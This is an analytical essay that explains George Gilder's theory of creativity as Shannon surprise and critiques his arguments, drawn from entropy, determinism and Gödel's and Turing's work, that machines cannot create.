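# George Gilder's theory of creativity as surprise, and his case that machines cannot create

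## Shannon's measure of surprise and the theory of creativity Gilder built on it

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American writer on economics and technology. He became widely known in 1981 with *Wealth and Poverty*, a book President Ronald Reagan often quoted. It defends supply-side economics, which looks for growth in production and low taxes more than in consumer demand. Gilder then turned to technology, as a venture capitalist and as the author of books such as *Microcosm*, on the rise of the microchip. He is also a founding fellow of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designing mind. He set out his theory of creativity in *Knowledge and Power* (2013) and developed it further in *Life after Google* (2018) and *Life after Capitalism* (2023). He holds that information is surprise, that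 economies grow through surprising new ideas, and that such ideas come only from free human minds, and he concludes that machines cannot create.

### What Shannon measured

The link between information and surprise comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon studied how to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. He acknowledged that messages usually mean something, but treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A telephone line has to carry whatever a caller might say, so its designer needs to know the range of possible messages and how probable each one is.

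Take a single message with probability p. The information it carries, which later writers call its surprisal, is

surprisal = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so the news that it did so carries 1 bit. Each halving of the probability adds another bit. A message that the receiver already knows for certain has probability 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, it carries 0 bits. The logarithm is there so that amounts of information add up: two coin tosses have four equally likely outcomes, each with probability 1/4, and the report of both carries 2 bits.

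Entropy is the average surprisal of everything a source might send, with each message weighted by how often it occurs:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Shannon worked an example with a source that produces four letters, each chosen independently of the last.

| Message | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
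| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 111 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.75 bits, the entropy of the source. With the codes in the last column, each letter takes an average of 1.75 binary digits, and Shannon proved that no code can average fewer. If all four letters were equally likely, the entropy would rise to 2 bits, the maximum for four letters. It would be 0 only if one letter were certain.

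The channel is the medium the signal travels through, such as a wire or a beam of light, and noise is any unpredictable change to the signal on the way. Shannon imagined a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones with equal probability, over a line that garbles one digit in a hundred. The line transmits information at 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. Shannon then made the noise so heavy that the digits received had no connection with the ones sent. Half of them would still be right by chance, but no information would get through, and flipping a coin at the receiving end would work just as well. The digits received would be as unpredictable as binary digits can be.

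### From surprise to enterprise

Gilder was writing about surprise well before he read Shannon. For *Wealth and Poverty* he had taken up a remark by the development economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman's *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967) describes a paper mill in East Pakistan whose planners had counted on the local bamboo forests. A few years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered, as it does once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The mill's managers imported pulp for a while, organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber and began research on faster-growing species. The mill might well end up with a broader supply than the one it had lost. "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us," Hirschman wrote. He concluded that because people cannot count on their own inventiveness, they would turn down many tasks they could complete. They take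 them on only because something (his "hiding hand") conceals the difficulties until it is too late to withdraw.

In *Surprise and Creativity*, a 2013 essay on the Washington Examiner's site, Gilder adds his own gloss that if creativity did not surprise, "we wouldn't need it and planning would work." In the essay's twelve-point summary of the economics of *Knowledge and Power*, the fifth point replaces "planning" with "socialism". Hirschman does not support this. Many of his cases were government projects, and he was explaining how plans can succeed despite the planners' mistakes. Gilder's remark does seem right in a more modest sense, since nobody can schedule an invention in detail when a full enough description of it would already be the invention.

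Shannon appeared to give Gilder the mathematics for this intuition (Gilder counts the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing as Shannon's forerunners). The twelve points begin with the claims that the economy is an information system, where most economists see a system of incentives, and that information is the opposite of order. As Gilder reads them, economists since Adam Smith have studied how a market returns to balance after a disturbance. A market in perfect balance, like a message known in advance, contains no new information. Gilder concludes that economists have left out the only source of growth, people making things nobody expected.

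This reading of Shannon is half right. A wholly predictable source does have zero entropy, but entropy is highest when every outcome is equally likely, which is plain randomness, like the static between radio stations. In a passage that the blog One Cosmos quotes in *Government* (2013), Gilder concedes that entropy cannot separate random noise from "a series of unrelated creative surprises". In *Knowledge and Power*, he therefore asks for "informative disorder", a mixture of order and upheaval. He offers no formula for it, and Shannon's cannot serve, since it peaks at the kind of disorder Gilder wants to keep out. He has to look beyond entropy for a way to tell a creation from static, and he looks partly in the medium that carries the message and partly in a trial that the message has to pass.

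Gilder's model for the medium is radio. A station adds a voice to an electromagnetic wave of known and regular form, and the receiver subtracts the wave to recover the voice. If the wave varied unpredictably, the receiver could not tell the variation from the speech. Gilder generalises this in his seventh point, that surprising ("high-entropy") creations need a carrier without surprises (a "low-entropy" one). In an economy, the carrier consists of property rights, the rule of law, stable money and modest taxes, and the message is the new venture. A government adds noise when it keeps changing the rules or promotes favoured firms. Gilder's main example is Steve Jobs and the iPod, which took most of a decade of design, manufacturing and distribution to get from idea to full market success. A steep rise in taxes or a new law against owning rights to music could have closed the channel at any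 time during those years.

Investors in long projects do want stable rules, and Gilder explains why vividly, but it is less clear that Shannon's mathematics adds anything to the explanation. Shannon's most famous theorem says that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate in bits per second, below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. Noise lowers the rate at which messages get through but does not rule out reliable messages, so the theorem does not show that the carrier must be free of surprises. Gilder also hasn't worked out the capacity of a legal system or said what doing so would involve. He allows that a rival's better product can be "overwhelming interference" for one entrepreneur while being a clear signal and a benefit to everyone else, so what counts as noise depends on whose message one has in mind.

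The sender in Gilder's theory is the entrepreneur. Gilder admits that he is adding to Shannon here, since Shannon supplied a theory of messages "without a theory of the ultimate source of the message" in a human mind with purposes of its own. His next admission seems more damaging. He writes that while an idea is still in the imagination, its entropy is "essentially infinite and unconstrained", and therefore irrelevant to economic models. Entropy becomes meaningful only once the entrepreneur starts choosing among actual materials and strategies. This is correct, because the formula needs a list of possible messages with a probability for each, and before the iPod nobody had a list with the iPod on it. But then Shannon's quantity applies, at best, to choices among existing options. It does not measure the making of a new option, which most people would call the creative part.

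Gilder then connects surprise to knowledge. He treats each business as an experiment that can fail. Customers may refuse the product and the firm may go bankrupt, but if it survives, the economy has gained knowledge. He argues that guarantees and bailouts prevent this learning because they remove the possibility of failure. Gilder therefore sees wealth as accumulated knowledge and points out, following the economist Thomas Sowell, that people in the Stone Age had the same natural resources as people today. A failed venture can also produce knowledge. The American Spectator's *Knowing All The Way*, a review of the book, gives the example of NeXT, Jobs's computer of the 1990s, which sold badly but whose operating system later became the core of the Apple Macintosh. *Life after Capitalism* summarizes the theory in four canons, which The New American lists as "wealth is knowledge", "growth is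 learning", "information is surprise" and "money is time".

This test is probably the best part of the theory, because it separates good surprises from bad ones, which entropy could not do. A business plan made of random words is at least as surprising as a brilliant one, but customers can tell them apart. Gilder tries to bring entropy back in by equating it with profit. He treats the interest rate as the return everyone expects, and profit or loss as the part nobody expected. But an unforeseen bankruptcy carries as many bits as an equally improbable triumph, so the market is still needed to distinguish good surprises from bad. Customers also judge the product, usually knowing little about how anyone arrived at it, so a design picked by lottery would pass if enough people bought the result. Gilder does not draw the consequence that passing the test is no evidence of a free mind at work, and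 he has to establish that part of his theory in some other way.

### "Freedom of choice"

Gilder links Shannon's theory to economics largely through the phrase "freedom of choice." In *Surprise and Creativity* he writes that the sender's freedom of choice is the gauge of information, that Shannon called this freedom entropy, and that Shannon thereby offers a way to put human freedom at the centre of economics. He goes further in *Knowledge and Power*, in a sentence Morris quotes in a review of the book: "A high entropy economy is necessarily a free economy."

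Warren Weaver, a mathematician and science administrator, popularized the phrase in his introductory essay to Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which reissued the 1948 paper as a book. Weaver wrote that information is "a measure of one's freedom of choice when one selects a message". (Shannon had asked how much "choice" a selection involves, with quotation marks around the word, or how uncertain we are of the outcome.) In Weaver's example, somebody must send either the entire King James Bible or the word "Yes". The information is one bit, because there are two options. He warned readers that the quantity belongs to the situation as a whole and that it is misleading to assign it to either message. He also described a speaker's successive choices as governed by probabilities, "at least from the point of view of the communication system", and called a source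 with low entropy one without a high degree of "randomness or of choice", treating the two words as interchangeable for his purposes.

A tossed coin therefore has freedom of choice in Weaver's sense. Gilder's own worked examples in *Knowledge and Power* are a coin, at 1 bit, and a die, at 2.58 bits. The die has more of this freedom, but nobody infers that it has more of a will. Shannon likewise treated written English and German as sources of the same mathematical kind as sequences of letters he had drawn with a table of random numbers. So high entropy does not show that there is free will behind a message. Free will does not always produce high entropy either. Someone who always keeps her promises is a source of very low entropy to people who know her, and most of us would not call her less free for it.

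Gilder could reply that Weaver called uncertainty desirable when it arises from the sender's freedom and undesirable when it arises from noise, which does give the sender a special place. But the engineer decides which part of the system to treat as the source, and the subtraction that took 1,000 bits down to 919 gives the same result whether the digits encode a poem or record coin tosses. A better reply would start from Weaver's qualification, "at least from the point of view of the communication system". The probabilities may describe a speaker from outside without explaining why she says what she says. That seems fair, and it means that Shannon's theory is compatible with free will, but it is equally compatible with the absence of free will. Anyone who holds that creation requires a free mind needs a further argument from outside the mathematics of communication.

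The sentence about a high-entropy economy fails even on Gilder's own terms. Prices in a hyperinflation are extremely hard to predict, which is why he says in his eighth point that money should be low in entropy. Elsewhere in the book, in another passage that Morris quotes, he calls entropy "Janus-faced", which is closer to the truth. One has to say which part of the economy is supposed to be surprising, and the formula doesn't specify that.

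### How reviewers received the economics

The reviewer in The American Spectator welcomed the theory as a guide to policy because it allows any government measure to be judged solely by whether it impedes the creation of new knowledge. The reviewer also accepts Gilder's view that growth has virtually no limits because wealth comes from knowledge, not matter, and repeats his example of Israel, where since 1948 the population has grown tenfold and agricultural output sixteenfold, while net water use has fallen by 10 percent. The example supports the claim that knowledge can stretch a scarce resource, but it gives weaker support to the claim that governments cannot guide such learning, because the Israeli state owns the country's water and plans its distribution.

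Per Bylund, an economist of the Austrian school (the free-market tradition of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek), was much less impressed in his review for Barron's, which Mises Wire excerpts in *Bylund reviews Gilder's 'Information Theory of Capitalism'*. He found parts of the book well argued but many of its arguments "simply old lore in new packaging". Hayek had written in 1945 about knowledge scattered among millions of people, and Bylund wanted to know what the new vocabulary added. *Det informationsteoretiska perspektivet på nationalekonomi* (Hedblom, 2013), a review in a Swedish economics journal, credits Gilder with interesting ideas about why flows of information may matter as much as incentives, but describes the theory as a kind of metaphor and many of its claims as exaggerated.

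Gilder has a partial answer to the charge of relabelling, because he disagrees with the Austrians on substance. Hayek thought that order could arise spontaneously, while Gilder insists that the carrier, meaning law and sound money, is the work of political leadership and sacrifice. Gilder also rejects the view of Israel Kirzner, another Austrian, that entrepreneurs notice price differences others have missed. He thinks they create something that did not exist before. But he can state both disagreements without mentioning entropy, and Shannon's theory makes neither of them stronger or weaker.

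Gilder could answer the charge of metaphor by saying that Shannon's theory is general because it ignores content, so it applies to a business plan as well as to a telephone call. He says something close to this himself. However, the theory applies only if somebody can list the possible messages and estimate their probabilities. A telephone engineer can do that from past traffic, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for inventions nobody has thought of yet. Gilder acknowledges that Shannon remained cautious about wider social uses of his theory until his death in 2001.

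## The argument from determinism: why Gilder says a machine cannot surprise

Gilder's first argument against creative machines begins with a definition from an essay about biology. In *Evolution and Me*, published in National Review, Gilder (2006) wrote that anything determined is predictable "and thus by definition not information". He was attacking Darwinian biologists, who in his view tried to reduce life to chemistry, and he used computers to support his case. People write a computer's software, and none of it comes from the silicon it runs on. Gilder took this as evidence that information comes from minds and never from matter.

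By 2018, when he was promoting *Life after Google*, Gilder was using the definition to argue against artificial intelligence. In an interview recorded that August (Hoover Institution, 2018), he described a deterministic system as a sealed one that always gives the same results for the same inputs, and said that computers are deterministic. He told the broadcaster Mark Levin that machines are deterministic "almost by definition" and that information is "what is not determined by the machine" (Mind Matters, *George Gilder explains what's wrong with "Google Marxism"*). In *Sage Against the Machine*, a Wall Street Journal interview by Tunku Varadarajan (2018), he said more briefly that "a surprise in a machine is a breakdown." The economist David Henderson, who reproduced much of that interview on Econlib, commented that he wasn't saying Gilder was right, though he thought Gilder was.

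Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Information is what is not determined. Whatever is determined is predictable, and a predictable message carries no information.
2. Machines are deterministic. From the same starting state and the same input, a machine always gives the same output.
3. So a machine adds no information to what people have put into it, and if it surprises them it is probably breaking down.
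4. To create is to add information. So machines cannot create.

The remark about breakdowns is true of many machines, such as brakes, that people need to be predictable. It also fits Gilder's picture of a predictable carrier that bears an unpredictable message, provided the machine is only the carrier. But a computer's results can be the message. Forecasters run a program because they don't know what it will predict, and when it predicts a storm that nobody expected, they learn something even though the chips have worked exactly as their designers intended. A surprising result therefore doesn't show that the machine is faulty, as a surprising circuit would. Gilder himself had drawn the necessary distinction in 2006, when he wrote that no knowledge of a computer's materials could tell anyone what it was computing.

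### What deterministic processing can add

Shannon's mathematics does support step 3 in one sense. Two dice, one red and one blue, can fall in 36 equally likely ways, so a report of both carries log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits. Now let a machine add the dice and report only the total. The entropy drops to 3.27 bits, because different rolls give the same total (six of them make 7, and only one makes 2). A machine can merge rolls in this way, or it can keep them all apart, for instance by reporting the blue die before the red. What it can't do is turn one roll into two different reports, since the same input always gives the same output. No deterministic rule, however elaborate, will get more than 5.17 bits out of two dice. In symbols, where X is the input and f the rule,

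H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

A program without any random input, such as one that prints the digits of π, has an output entropy of 0.

Algorithmic information gives a similar result and does not require probabilities, which is an advantage here, because nobody has probabilities for inventions. The algorithmic information in a string of symbols, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program f turns an input x into an output f(x). Anyone could reproduce the output by writing down f and x, together with a short fixed instruction to run one on the other. So

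K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is the length of that instruction. The output contains hardly any more algorithmic information than the program and the input together. Gilder thinks highly of this theory. In *Evolution and Me* he cites one of its founders, Gregory Chaitin, to argue that the laws of physics and chemistry contain far less information than living things do.

The limit is real, but it may leave a machine a lot of room. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on an enormous collection of human writing, all of which counts as input. The more serious difficulty for Gilder is that human reasoning is subject to the same limit.

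Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement takes one line, and the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995 takes more than a hundred pages. A program could list every valid proof from the standard axioms of mathematics, shortest first, and stop at the first one that ends with Fermat's theorem. It might run for longer than the age of the universe, but algorithmic information depends only on the length of the program. The program needs only the axioms, the one-line statement and some instructions for searching, so the proof it found would contain little more information than those. Wiles's proof no doubt takes a different route, and the choice of route adds some bits. But padding the proof with irrelevant lines would also add bits, so the number of bits doesn't measure what people admire in Wiles's work.

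Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as a paradox. They note that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms with no outside information. Their other example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of chess and the learning procedure are both short, but they produced superhuman play and megabytes of learned numbers. By both Shannon's measure and the algorithmic one, almost no information had appeared. Finzi and colleagues conclude that neither quantity is what people mean when they say that a proof or a chess program has given them something new.

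Gilder comes close to the same problem in the Hoover Institution interview. He dismisses the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov because, he says, chess is a deterministic problem and such problems are "irrelevant to information". But Kasparov was playing the same game, so if the computer's moves carry no information because the rules already settle which move is best, neither do Kasparov's. One could accept this and say that only the people who devise games and choose axioms are creative, but then very few people would count as creators, and Wiles would not be among them.

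### Surprise depends on who is calculating

Step 1 moves from "determined" to "predictable" as if the words meant the same thing. A very large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take far more computing power than anyone has. Whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it and how much time they have.

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made this point in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In 1950 Alan Turing replied to her and to a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said that machines surprised him very often, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection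 rested on the mistaken assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who is shown a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had also written a small, entirely deterministic program for the computer at Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its results to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried.

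Finzi and colleagues measure this. Given some data and a limit on computing time, they look for the program that minimizes the sum of its length and the average surprisal that remains in the data after it has made its predictions. The remaining surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time. They call the program's length epiplexity, and it measures the structure that such an observer could learn from the data.

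Deterministic processes can increase both. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long string of bits. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit string, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers assume, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the string from a million coin tosses, and its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits.

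That is only static, of course, and nobody would call it creative. The more relevant experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules:

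| Rule | What the models learned | Remaining randomness | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | nearly everything, quickly | low | low |
| 30 | nothing | high | low |
| 54 | more and more as training continued | medium | high |

All three are short deterministic rules. Rule 30 produced noise, while rule 54 produced a mixture of order and unpredictability that was worth studying. Gilder had asked for something like this in *Knowledge and Power*, where he called it "informative disorder" but gave no formula. Epiplexity may be the nearest thing to a formula so far, but a machine can produce it from a one-line rule, which is awkward for his argument. Epiplexity also doesn't measure value, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

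A defender of Gilder might reply that the surprise only reflects the observer's ignorance, since the machine works out what its rule already implied and someone with unlimited computing power would find nothing new in the result. That is correct, but the same person would find nothing new in Wiles's proof. Gilder's economics is about customers and investors, who have very limited computing power and learn things by seeing how they turn out. If what they learn from an entrepreneur counts as knowledge, then what they learn from a machine cannot be discounted because a better calculator could have worked it out in advance.

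Gilder also relies on the difference between determined and predictable when he discusses the technology he most admires, the blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions protected by cryptography. *Life After Google* sets out a "great divide between creativity and determinism". Gilder puts cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of data, on the creative side, along with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance changes the weather weeks later. Both are standard examples of deterministic processes. A hash function always gives the same fingerprint for the same data, and it is useful because nobody can tell what the fingerprint will be without doing the calculation. The butterfly effect is a feature of equations that contain no randomness.

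### Sampling and "minus information"

Step 2, that machines are deterministic, also needs qualifying. Turing described computers with a random element in 1950, and today's language models usually have one. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Suppose only four words are possible, with the same probabilities as Shannon's four letters, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the software always takes the most likely word, the choice has an entropy of 0 bits, and the same prompt always leads to the same continuation. If the software instead samples, drawing a word at random according to the probabilities, the entropy is 1.75 bits. A hundred such choices would have a total entropy of 175 bits.

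A good technical reply, which Finzi and colleagues note, is that the random draws normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so the whole process is still deterministic. If the seed is 64 bits, the text has at most 64 bits of entropy, however long it is, just as the total of two dice can't have more entropy than the 5.17 bits in the rolls themselves. But engineers can easily take the random numbers from a physical source instead, such as electrical noise, and then the machine is no longer deterministic in Gilder's sense. The text would read much the same either way, which suggests that determinism isn't what matters.

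In the Hoover Institution interview, Gilder says that Google's engineers simulate creativity by adding randomness to their machines, but that "randomness is minus information", so they remove information when they think they are adding it. Moments earlier he had defined information as surprise, as "unexpected bits", and as entropy. In the essay on Financial Sense that sums up *Knowledge and Power*, he calls entropy "a measure of surprise, disorder, randomness, noise, disequilibrium, and complexity" and lists determinism among its opposites. If information is entropy and entropy measures randomness, then adding randomness adds information. Gilder is therefore inconsistent when he uses entropy to fault machines for being predictable but drops it when randomness makes them unpredictable.

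In sampling, the random draw helps choose the message, so it belongs to the source rather than the channel, and randomness in a source raises its entropy. Gilder is probably thinking of noise on a telephone line, which garbles a message that has already been chosen and so reduces the information that gets through.

Still, Gilder is surely right that throwing dice is not creating. A model that picked every word with equal probability would have the highest possible entropy but would write gibberish. Sampling disproves the claim that machines must be predictable, but it does not show that they can do anything worthwhile.

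### Surprise that passes a test

Gilder's economics contains a better answer than "minus information". He holds that a surprise becomes knowledge only when it survives a test it could have failed. He could therefore drop the claim that machines cannot surprise and say instead that their surprises are worthless until somebody tests them. That would explain his contempt for randomness, but he would have to give up entropy as the measure of creation.

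A machine can do the testing too. In Turing's example, it searches for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It can draw numbers at random, check each one and discard the failures until it reaches 81, which passes because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Engineers search for better designs in the same way, using a simulation as the test, and one program can propose proofs while another checks them line by line. Because the candidates can fail, and nearly all do, the survivors ought to count as knowledge by Gilder's definition.

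Gilder also answered this in *Evolution and Me*. He said that genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions in imitation of evolution, carry the scientist's fingerprints. Somebody has to supply a "target sequence" to aim at or a "fitness function", a rule that scores the candidates. He took this as proof that creation needs an intelligence with a purpose.

Gilder is right that a program discovers nothing when it finds a target sequence already written into it. But a fitness function specifies what would count as success without specifying what will succeed. Turing's machine had the condition on the digits but not the number 81. Gilder accepts this distinction in economics, where customers set the test and the entrepreneur gets the credit for passing it. The iPod's inventors, for example, get the credit for inventing it, even though its buyers decided whether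 it succeeded.

A critic might object that people build both the machine and its test, whereas customers did not build Steve Jobs. That difference is real, but it concerns where the creator came from. Jobs had parents and teachers, and as Turing remarked, nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. A narrower version of Gilder's objection seems to survive, which is that customers can want something no one had thought of specifying, while a fitness function is usually fixed in advance. How far machines can go without a test that people have written for them is a question for experiment, and the definition of information won't settle it.

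### Whether the argument also applies to brains

Another problem is that nothing in the argument is specific to machines. In *Evolution and Me* Gilder defines information by "its independence from physical determination". Brains are physical objects. If they obey physical law and that law is deterministic, then an entrepreneur's idea was determined before she had it, and by Gilder's definition it isn't information. Physics may not be deterministic, since quantum events are usually understood to happen by chance. But then the brain would be like a language model that samples its words using electrical noise, and Gilder has already said that randomness is minus information.

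Gilder avoids this conclusion by denying that matter alone can explain the mind. He calls the belief that it can the "materialist superstition" and argues that it is self-refuting. He quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1927 that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he would have no reason to suppose his beliefs were true, including the belief that his brain was made of atoms.

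Haldane's argument is weaker than it looks, because a process can be both physical and reliable. The motions of atoms determine what a pocket calculator displays, yet people have good reason to trust it, because its parts are arranged so that the physical process follows the rules of arithmetic. Gilder would answer that the calculator is reliable because an engineer designed it, consistent with his view that "wherever there is information, there is a preceding intelligence." But that reply depends on rejecting evolution, the usual explanation of how brains came to be reliable, so it gives readers who accept evolution no reason to agree with him.

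Gilder says human beings show that intelligence and creativity can exist "fully within nature", so he is not simply appealing to a soul. He sees nature as a hierarchy whose higher levels use the lower ones but can't be reduced to them. He writes that knowledge of physics and chemistry gives no insight into the origins of life or the nature of intelligence. Many philosophers who reject intelligent design would accept some form of this view. However, his list of things that physics cannot explain also includes "the processes of computation". This puts both computers and minds above physics in his hierarchy, so he needs another principle to separate them. He proposes that the word is subordinate to mind, so minds can produce words and programs but can't be produced by them, which is very nearly the conclusion he set out to prove.

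In *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a review of *Life after Google*, David Gerard complains that Gilder mixes in his religious beliefs "as, literally, claims about mathematics". Gilder says he was still mostly secular when he first came to think that information precedes matter, and he presents the idea as a finding from his study of science and technology. Whatever its origin, the idea does not come from Shannon. Gilder needs a reason to think that minds can do what no mechanism can, and he believes he has one in a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930.

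## The argument from Gödel's theorem and Turing's oracle, and the rejection of superintelligence

Gilder had already used the theorem in his 2013 essay for the Washington Examiner. Gödel, he wrote, showed that all logical systems depend on axioms they cannot prove, and Alan Turing then found that computers likewise depend on an "oracle" outside them. Turing wrote that the oracle "cannot be a machine", and Gilder took it to be a conscious person, either the programmer of a computer or the entrepreneur in an economy. He repeated the argument in *Life after Google* and in *Gaming AI* (2020), a book of about fifty pages from the Discovery Institute. If computers can't transcend the people who program them, he concludes, nobody will ever build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every intellectual task.

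### What Gödel proved

A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, all exact enough for a machine to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. In 1931 Gödel published a proof that one very comprehensive system, a variant of Bertrand Russell's, and a large family of its extensions were incomplete. Turing and others later generalized the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor refute. By Gödel's second theorem, such a system also can't prove its own consistency.

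Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that "this is a proof of that" became a relation between numbers, which the system could express. He then constructed a statement, usually called G, that is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G. Suppose the system proved G. Some number would then encode the proof, the system could confirm this by calculation, and it would have refuted G as well as proved it. So a consistent system does not prove G, and G is therefore true. (To show that the system doesn't refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed it in 1936 with a more complicated statement.)

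Gilder's version is a different and much older idea, known since Euclid, that a proof has to start from something unproved. Gödel discovered that adding axioms never settles every statement. The two ideas are separate, because elementary Euclidean geometry rests on axioms and yet the logician Alfred Tarski proved that it is complete. Gilder's claim in *Life after Google* that "all logical schemes are incomplete" is therefore false. A statement such as G, which one system leaves open, can also be proved in a stronger system, if only by adding it as an axiom, and a computer can find G mechanically from a description of the original system.

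In the Hoover Institution interview, Gilder also credits Gödel with overthrowing Isaac Newton's deterministic world. But the theorem concerns what a system can prove, and a computer that prints the theorems of an incomplete system is as deterministic as any other.

### Turing's oracle

In 1936 Turing described the abstract computer now known as a Turing machine and proved that there are questions no such machine can answer. In the modern version, no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running. Three years later, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing asked how far one could get by repeatedly repairing a system's incompleteness. He pointed out that Gödel's theorem shows how to turn a system into a more complete one. One can repeat this step, combine all the resulting systems into a larger one, and start again from there.

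The oracle appears in a short section on harder problems. Turing had defined a class of "number-theoretic" problems, which ask whether a certain kind of calculation gives zero for infinitely many whole numbers. One example is whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. He then imagined a machine that could consult an oracle with the right answer to every such question. His earlier result implied that no machine can answer them all, so the oracle can't be a machine. Turing also showed that there would be new questions that machines with this oracle couldn't answer, so even the oracle doesn't remove incompleteness.

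A programmer supplies a finite list of instructions, which the computer can then run without consulting her. Nothing in Turing's mathematics prevents another machine from writing that list. The programmer is also not an oracle in Turing's sense, because an oracle could answer the question about pairs of primes, and every other question of that form, on request.

Gilder's reading resembles a more respectable one, mentioned in the essay *Alan Turing*, in which the oracle corresponds to human "intuition", the faculty by which people see that a Gödel statement is true. Turing did think that his growing chain of systems needed intuition, because no mechanical rule always picks the right way to extend it. But that is intuition about which mathematical steps are sound, and it has little to do with writing programs. Turing didn't conclude that machines cannot think. First Things' *AI Doesn’t Know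 What It’s Doing* quotes his prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should eventually expect them "to take control". Gilder seems to know this, since his book *Gaming AI*, as summarized in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines*, acknowledges that both Turing and Shannon thought a machine could be built that would act like a human brain.

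Gilder's claim that Shannon "translated Gödel's and Turing's findings" into a theory of communication is also wrong. Shannon knew Turing, but his 1948 paper starts from work by the engineers Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley on telegraphy and the transmission of information. Its theorems are about probabilities, codes and error rates. They don't follow from incompleteness or imply it.

### Lucas and Penrose

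The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made a far better case against mechanical minds in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it from 1989 onwards. Suppose somebody claims that a machine can do everything a mathematician can do in arithmetic. The statements the machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system, F. If F is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel statement, G. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so she can do something the machine can't. Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to her mind, since the same argument applies to any machine.

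The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To outdo the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to include every method of proof she would ever accept. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building one from principles that looked evident, and in 1902 Russell found a contradiction in it. If the mathematician is herself a consistent machine of this kind, then by the second theorem she cannot prove her own consistency.

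Lucas replied that an inconsistent system of ordinary logic proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice a contradiction go back and correct something. He thought human mistakes were more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than like a flaw in its rules. He also argued that whoever offers a machine as a model of the mind must first vouch for its consistency. His reply has some force, since it is hard to reason at all without trusting one's own reasoning. But that trust doesn't prove that one's reasoning is consistent, and a machine could also proceed on trust and revise its beliefs when they conflict. Penrose tried to do without a separate proof of consistency by asking what would follow if mathematicians knew which machine they were. At most, his argument would show that they can't know which machine they are, though they might still be machines.

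Gödel hoped that minds were superior to machines. Sieg reports that he claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. In 1951 he made the mind's superiority to any finite machine a central theme of a lecture. But Koellner points out that Gödel did not argue that his theorems implied this superiority. He thought they showed only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind can ever solve. Raatikainen lists logicians and philosophers who consider the simple argument flawed, beginning with Gödel and Turing.

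Even a successful version of the Gödel argument would show only that people can recognise certain truths of arithmetic that a given machine can't prove. Gilder needs it to show that machines can't invent things like the iPod. Penrose explains the mind's supposed advantage by unknown physics in the brain. That is a materialist theory of the kind Gilder rejects, and it leaves open whether engineers could one day build a device that uses the same physics.

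### Chaitin's "math of creativity"

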